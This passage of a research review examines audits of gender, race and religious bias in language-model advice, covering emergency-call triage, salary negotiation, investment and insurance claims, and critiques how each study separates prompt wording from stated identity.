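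The cues made almost no difference when a violent crime was under way. The average change in priority was 0.015 levels in those calls and 0.207 levels in more ambiguous ones, such as a report of a man loitering near a monument. The next table shows the average size of the change for each cue, regardless of direction.

| Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or a Muslim name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
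| Woman instead of man | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Suspect described as Black | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The average over all three cues is almost the same in the two languages (0.133 and 0.128), which hides the opposite patterns for gender and race. The gender result is unlikely to be only noise, because it went in the same direction in three different calls. In the call about being followed home at night, for example, models gave a woman a higher priority than a man by 0.27 levels in English and 0.37 in Mandarin. But each cue had only five calls, so another set of calls could give a different result.

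Guey and colleagues attribute the differences to language, but their translator also replaced the streets, towns and institutions with Chinese ones, so language and place changed together. The cue may also mean something different in the new setting. In most Chinese cities, describing a suspect as a Black man narrows the search much more than it does in Chicago, and may suggest that he is a foreigner.

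Separating language from place would take four versions of each call, of which the researchers tested two.

| | American setting | Chinese setting |
|---|---|---|
| Call in English | tested | not tested |
| Call in Mandarin | not tested | tested |

Comparing the gender gap in English and Mandarin calls from the same American street would show the effect of language, while the effect of place would show in a comparison of Mandarin calls from American and Chinese streets. The missing versions matter in practice because an American emergency centre considering one of these models would receive calls from Mandarin speakers in its own city.

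## Gender, with identical prompts and with the prompts people write

The audit of freelancers' hourly rates found no significant gap between men and women in any of its eight models. A year later, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models how job candidates should negotiate their terms. All four told women to aim for lower salaries than equally qualified men.

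### Advice on negotiating a job

Born and colleagues sent 86,000 queries in two studies. For the first, they modelled their prompts on what mid- and senior-level professionals had written to an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. The candidate was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, was 35 or 45 years old, and explicitly stated that they were a man or a woman. Across 6,000 queries, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 more for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age. The confidence interval is narrow ($2,097 to $2,720), but it describes these prompts better than jobs in general because the study covered only three occupations.

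The researchers preregistered the second study. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, using several names typical of White Americans for each gender. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The average was $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same for all four models, than on the average.

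The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men. Claude's ranges were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as greater flexibility for men, but ranges tend to widen as salaries rise, so the difference may just reflect the higher salaries suggested for men.

The more original part of the audit covers everything other than salary. In the first study, 80 per cent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 per cent of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. These are shares of mentions, so they don't show what proportion of women or men received each suggestion. If childcare came up in 8 per cent of the answers to women and 2 per cent of the answers to men, women would account for 80 per cent of the mentions even though most women never saw the suggestion. Common terms such as health and retirement benefits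 came up about equally often for women and men.

In the second study, each model ranked the same 25 employment terms by priority. The table shows the largest differences as odds ratios in favour of the group named.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 1.64 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 1.59 |
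| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 1.37 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 1.33 |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. These counts overstate how broad the differences are, because each term that moves up a ranking pushes another down. A strong preference for giving women parental leave and remote work would by itself lower several other terms on their lists.

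To test whether the pattern followed traditional roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women (absolute correlation 0.71).

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preference to someone who has expressed none is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are answering the objection that the models are right about what people want, since women may on average care more about flexible hours and men more about pay. They also cite evidence that this difference shrinks when people see how much later pay they give up for family-friendly terms. The first argument is stronger, at least for salary. A woman who wants to work from home two days a week has no reason to open a salary negotiation with a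 lower figure unless she has decided to trade pay for that flexibility, and nobody in these prompts had.

### Whether thin prompts explain the gap

Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models little information about the candidates in their first study. Without details such as whether someone has children, what they earn now or how ambitious they are, a model may default to what is typical of their gender. The freelancers' profiles described their services and skills, which left less to fill in. This would explain why only one audit found a gap. It would also fit the finding that numerical anchors shrank most of the gaps in GPT-4's answers about bicycles and salaries.

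Comparing the two audits can't isolate the effect of the amount of information, because they also used different models and different questions. The prompts in one requested "the right hourly rate" for a freelancer, while those in the other requested advice on how much to ask for. A proper test would vary only the amount of information.

In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) asked 33 models from five companies for investment advice, using prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which hold shares, than men. On savings of $100,000 that is $1,800, which would cost a woman about $90 in the first year if shares returned five percentage points more than safer investments. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompts included more information about the investor,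 so missing information explains only part of it.

In an audit from India, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) described invented people to GPT-4o by gender and details such as age, education and employment, but not their finances. GPT-4o had to give each person financial advice and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after following it. Because the prompts left out finances, the "before" estimates show what GPT-4o assumed about men and women.

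| Assumed resources before any advice, in thousands of rupees | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ages 18 to 70 | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Median, ages 18 to 70 | 25 | 27 | 8.0% |
| Mean, age 25 only, with the person's district stated | 23.0 | 23.6 | 2.5% |
| Median, age 25 only, with the person's district stated | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Mahajan emphasises the 60.1 per cent gap between the means, but the median man and woman started with almost the same amount. GPT-4o assigned very large sums to some older people, which raised the means. However, the gap was not limited to these people, since among people described as employed, the median man started with 36.6 per cent more than the median woman.

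In GPT-4o's projections, men had 123,300 rupees more than women on average after the advice. About four fifths of that gap, 99,300 rupees, was already in the starting resources GPT-4o assumed, and the rest came from the gains it projected from its advice. Women's resources grew proportionally faster, by 59 per cent compared with 46 per cent for men.

Mahajan also concludes that stating the district sharply reduces the gender gap, which would be good evidence for the thin-prompt explanation. But the gap may have shrunk because the version with districts left out the 70-year-olds. To save money, it included only people aged 25, and at that age the median man and woman already started level without a district in the prompt. Running the district version at several ages, or comparing the means for 25-year-olds alone, would show whether the district or the change in ages reduced the gap.

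The advice itself also differed. GPT-4o suggested a job in retail or hospitality to one man, and training in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts to the matching woman. A second language model compared the answers for men and women and classified more than 96 per cent of pairs as biased. Human reviewers nearly always agreed. But Mahajan collected only one answer per prompt, so some of these differences may be random variation.

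GPT-4o was also one of the models in the freelancer audit, where it recommended almost the same rates for both sexes. Because both results come from the same model, the contrast between them supports the thin-prompt explanation a little more than the contrast with Born and colleagues does, though the countries and tasks still differ. Together, these results suggest that detail in the prompt reduces gender gaps but does not reliably remove them. Testing only bare prompts will therefore tend to exaggerate the gap for users who explain themselves at length, while testing only full profiles will miss gaps that affect users who give less detail.

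### What audits of two genders miss

All these audits compared men with women, but some people are neither, and many forms let people leave their gender blank. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues) tested how six models assessed 1,388 claims for vehicle damage when the claimant's gender was male, female, non-binary or "Not Specified". Each claim had a photograph of the damage and details of the vehicle and its insurance cover. The researchers also varied whether the prompt contained the claimant's name and a short description of the accident, for 133,248 assessments in total.

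When the prompt included both the name and the description, none of the six models treated men and women significantly differently, so an ordinary audit would have passed them all. Across all versions of the prompt, however, the researchers found nine significant differences, eight of which involved claimants who were non-binary or whose gender was unspecified. They conclude that the bias affects these two groups almost exclusively.

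The count is weaker evidence than it seems. The four gender categories make six pairs, only one of which compares men with women. If the nine significant differences were spread randomly across the pairs, seven or eight would involve a non-binary or unspecified claimant. Seven of the nine also came from GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed none.

A second problem is that each category had only one name, with the man always called James, the woman Mary, the non-binary claimant Alex and the unspecified claimant Taylor. When the prompt had a name but no description, GPT-4o awarded the unspecified claimant $147 more than the man, $242 more than the non-binary claimant and $288 more than the woman. Without the names, this advantage was no longer significant. GPT-4o may have been responding to "Taylor" rather than to the blank gender field, and the same doubt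 applies to six of the eight differences. Giving each of several neutral names to claimants in all four categories would resolve this doubt.

Names can't explain two remaining differences. When prompts included the description but no name, GPT-4o awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men, and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 91.2 per cent of non-binary claimants and 89.4 per cent of those whose gender was unspecified. Both differences favoured non-binary claimants, so an auditor looking only for harm to a minority might overlook them, although an insurer would still be paying people differently for the same damage.

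The study doesn't establish that non-binary people face more bias than women do, but it shows that a test of only men and women can't answer the question. "Not Specified" also needs separate treatment, because it describes what a person chose to disclose rather than a gender, and that choice may itself affect a model's output.

The only significant gap between men and women was $128 in men's favour, from GPT-4o in prompts that gave a name but no description of the accident. The gap was not significant when the description was included, which fits the thin-prompt explanation. But prompts with neither a name nor a description showed no significant gap either. A gender word in a form may be a weaker cue than the same word next to a name like "Mary".

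### Prompts written by a thousand adults

In every audit so far in this section, the researchers wrote the prompts, so the results leave out any effect of what women and men choose to ask. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured both that effect and the effect of a stated gender.

The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults online and asked each to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. After screening out low-effort answers and those that appeared to come from an AI, they had messages from 952 people. The messages were short, averaging 43 words for the description and 27 for each question, and only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

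Men were much more likely to bring up stocks and investment strategy, while women more often brought up debt and safe places for money, such as certificates of deposit and credit unions. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey lists "family", "grocery" and "pay" among the words typical of women, and "strategy", "crypto" and "growth" among those typical of men.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 working lives. For each year of each life, the program picked a set of messages by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures with the simulated person's own. For instance, one 25-year-old had written that they earned around $75,000 and had saved $80,000. For a simulated 26-year-old, these became $68,810 and $24,380, and the rest of the wording stayed the same. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the answer into amounts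 to spend, save and invest. The simulated person followed the advice, and the program then drew that year's pay and investment returns.

Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation once with only women's messages and once with only men's, giving the simulated people the same luck with jobs and markets both times. With the women's messages, they had an average of $60,000 (4.1 per cent) less at age 60. They had saved almost exactly as much, but had held an average of 2.94 percentage points less of their wealth in shares.

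Shares usually earn more over decades but can lose more in a bad year, so lower average wealth also came with less risk. The gap shows that two people with the same finances could end up with different amounts of wealth because of how somebody phrased a question, but not that every woman would be worse off.

### Splitting the gap

To separate what people wrote from how GPT-5.2 responded to their gender, the researchers took the 83 per cent of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Each time the simulation used one, they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start. Half of each gender's prompts therefore stated the wrong gender.

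They then estimated how much each factor changed the recommended share of wealth in diversified equity funds that year:

change in equity share = −0.96 × (a woman wrote it) − 0.54 × (the label is "woman") + an adjustment for age, income and employment

The bracketed terms are 1 when true and 0 when false, which gives four cases. The table sets the first case to zero and shows the other three in percentage points relative to it.

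| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −0.96 − 0.54 = −1.50 |

The wording accounts for 0.96 points of the full 1.50-point difference (64 per cent), and the label for 0.54 points (36 per cent). These are the paper's "two-thirds" and "one-third". Both estimates have a standard error of 0.15 points, so both effects are clearly present, but their shares are less certain. A rough calculation from those errors puts the wording's share between 50 and 78 per cent.

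An audit with identical prompts compares cells within a row and would have found a gap of 0.54 points. An analysis of usage logs compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and would have found a gap of 1.50 points, but could not have identified the cause.

The two parts add up because the equation assumes that the label has the same effect on men's and women's prompts. If adding "I am a woman" changed GPT-5.2's answers to questions about crypto more than its answers to other questions, for example, the two parts would no longer simply add up.

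The split also applies to one year's advice on equity funds, not to the wealth gap at 60, so Vereckey's article goes further than the experiment when it applies the split to wealth. To measure the label effect, the researchers had to add a statement that the writers had left out and drop the prompts that mentioned being a wife or a mother. Those may be the prompts in which gender affects the answer most.

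The gender label made no difference to advice about individual stocks, crypto, gold and similar holdings, but women's prompts led to 0.19 points less in these assets than men's. Such holdings are riskier in the simulation without a higher expected return, so less of them is arguably better advice. Race labels also had no clear effect on advice about equity funds, although prompts written by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in these funds than prompts written by White respondents. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers train models to handle statements like "I am Black" carefully, so a name or a dialect might have had more effect.

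The label effect of 0.54 points is less than a third of the 1.8 points that Foltyn and Olsson found. It may be smaller because real prompts mention things like debts and worries, which leave a model less to infer from gender, but the two studies also used different models and measures. No single user could notice an effect of either size, because the recommended share in equities typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points when the researchers sent the same prompt five times.

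### Whether the larger part counts as bias

The case against calling it bias is that advice should depend on the question. Someone with credit card debt should usually pay it off before buying shares, and someone who asks about safe investments has said something about how much risk they want. GPT-5.2 responded sensibly to such details. It recommended 2.1 points less in equities when prompts mentioned attitudes to risk, and more saving and fewer shares when they mentioned inflation or a possible recession. A man who sent the same words under the same label would have received the same kind of answer. An auditor who demanded equal averages would be asking the model to ignore these differences in wording, which would make its advice worse.

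Choukhmane also defends some differences based on gender itself. He told Vereckey that men and women "have different life expectancy and income risk", and an adviser who knows a client's sex can reasonably use both facts. This defence concerns the effect of the label, which is the smaller part of the difference, since the larger part remains when the label is the same. It also fits the results poorly. Women live longer on average, which is a reason to save more, but the label "woman" had no significant effect on the saving rate, and the estimate pointed towards saving less. Higher income risk is a better reason for holding fewer shares, but it varies enormously between a tenured teacher and a freelance photographer, and a model could ask about it. Choukhmane and colleagues call gender a coarse signal and would prefer models to tell users when they rely on it.

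The larger part is arguably bias, because GPT-5.2 can't tell from 27 words why a woman doesn't mention shares. She may dislike risk, or she may not know that index funds exist. If the model treats the omission as a preference, it gives the least help with investing to the people who know least about it. The study found some evidence of this. Respondents who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also wrote prompts that led to 4.1 per cent less wealth at 60, again mainly through fewer shares. A rule of answering only what the user asks could therefore have a disparate impact on women.

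The wording may also reveal the writer's gender. *Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4 in which the prompts implied gender only through stereotypically male or female professions. The advice was more risk-averse for women, according to ISRAEL21c's *Why is ChatGPT mansplaining finances to women?*. A profession also suggests an income, which could also explain that result. But the result raises the possibility that some of the 0.96 points come from GPT-5.2 associating groceries and family with women, and women with caution, even when the prompt begins with "I am a man". In that case, the larger part would include some of the same stereotyping as the smaller one.

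The label effect is easier to condemn than the wording effect, because nothing about the person's finances or wishes changed. The wording effect still needs an explanation, and calling all of it bias would be premature. A further experiment could supply much of that explanation by having the model first ask everyone the same few questions, about debts, emergency savings, when they will need the money and how they would feel about losing a fifth of it. If women and men who gave the same answers then got the same advice, the original gap came from missing information, and developers could fix it by having the model ask these questions. If a gap remained, the model would be reacting to how people write.
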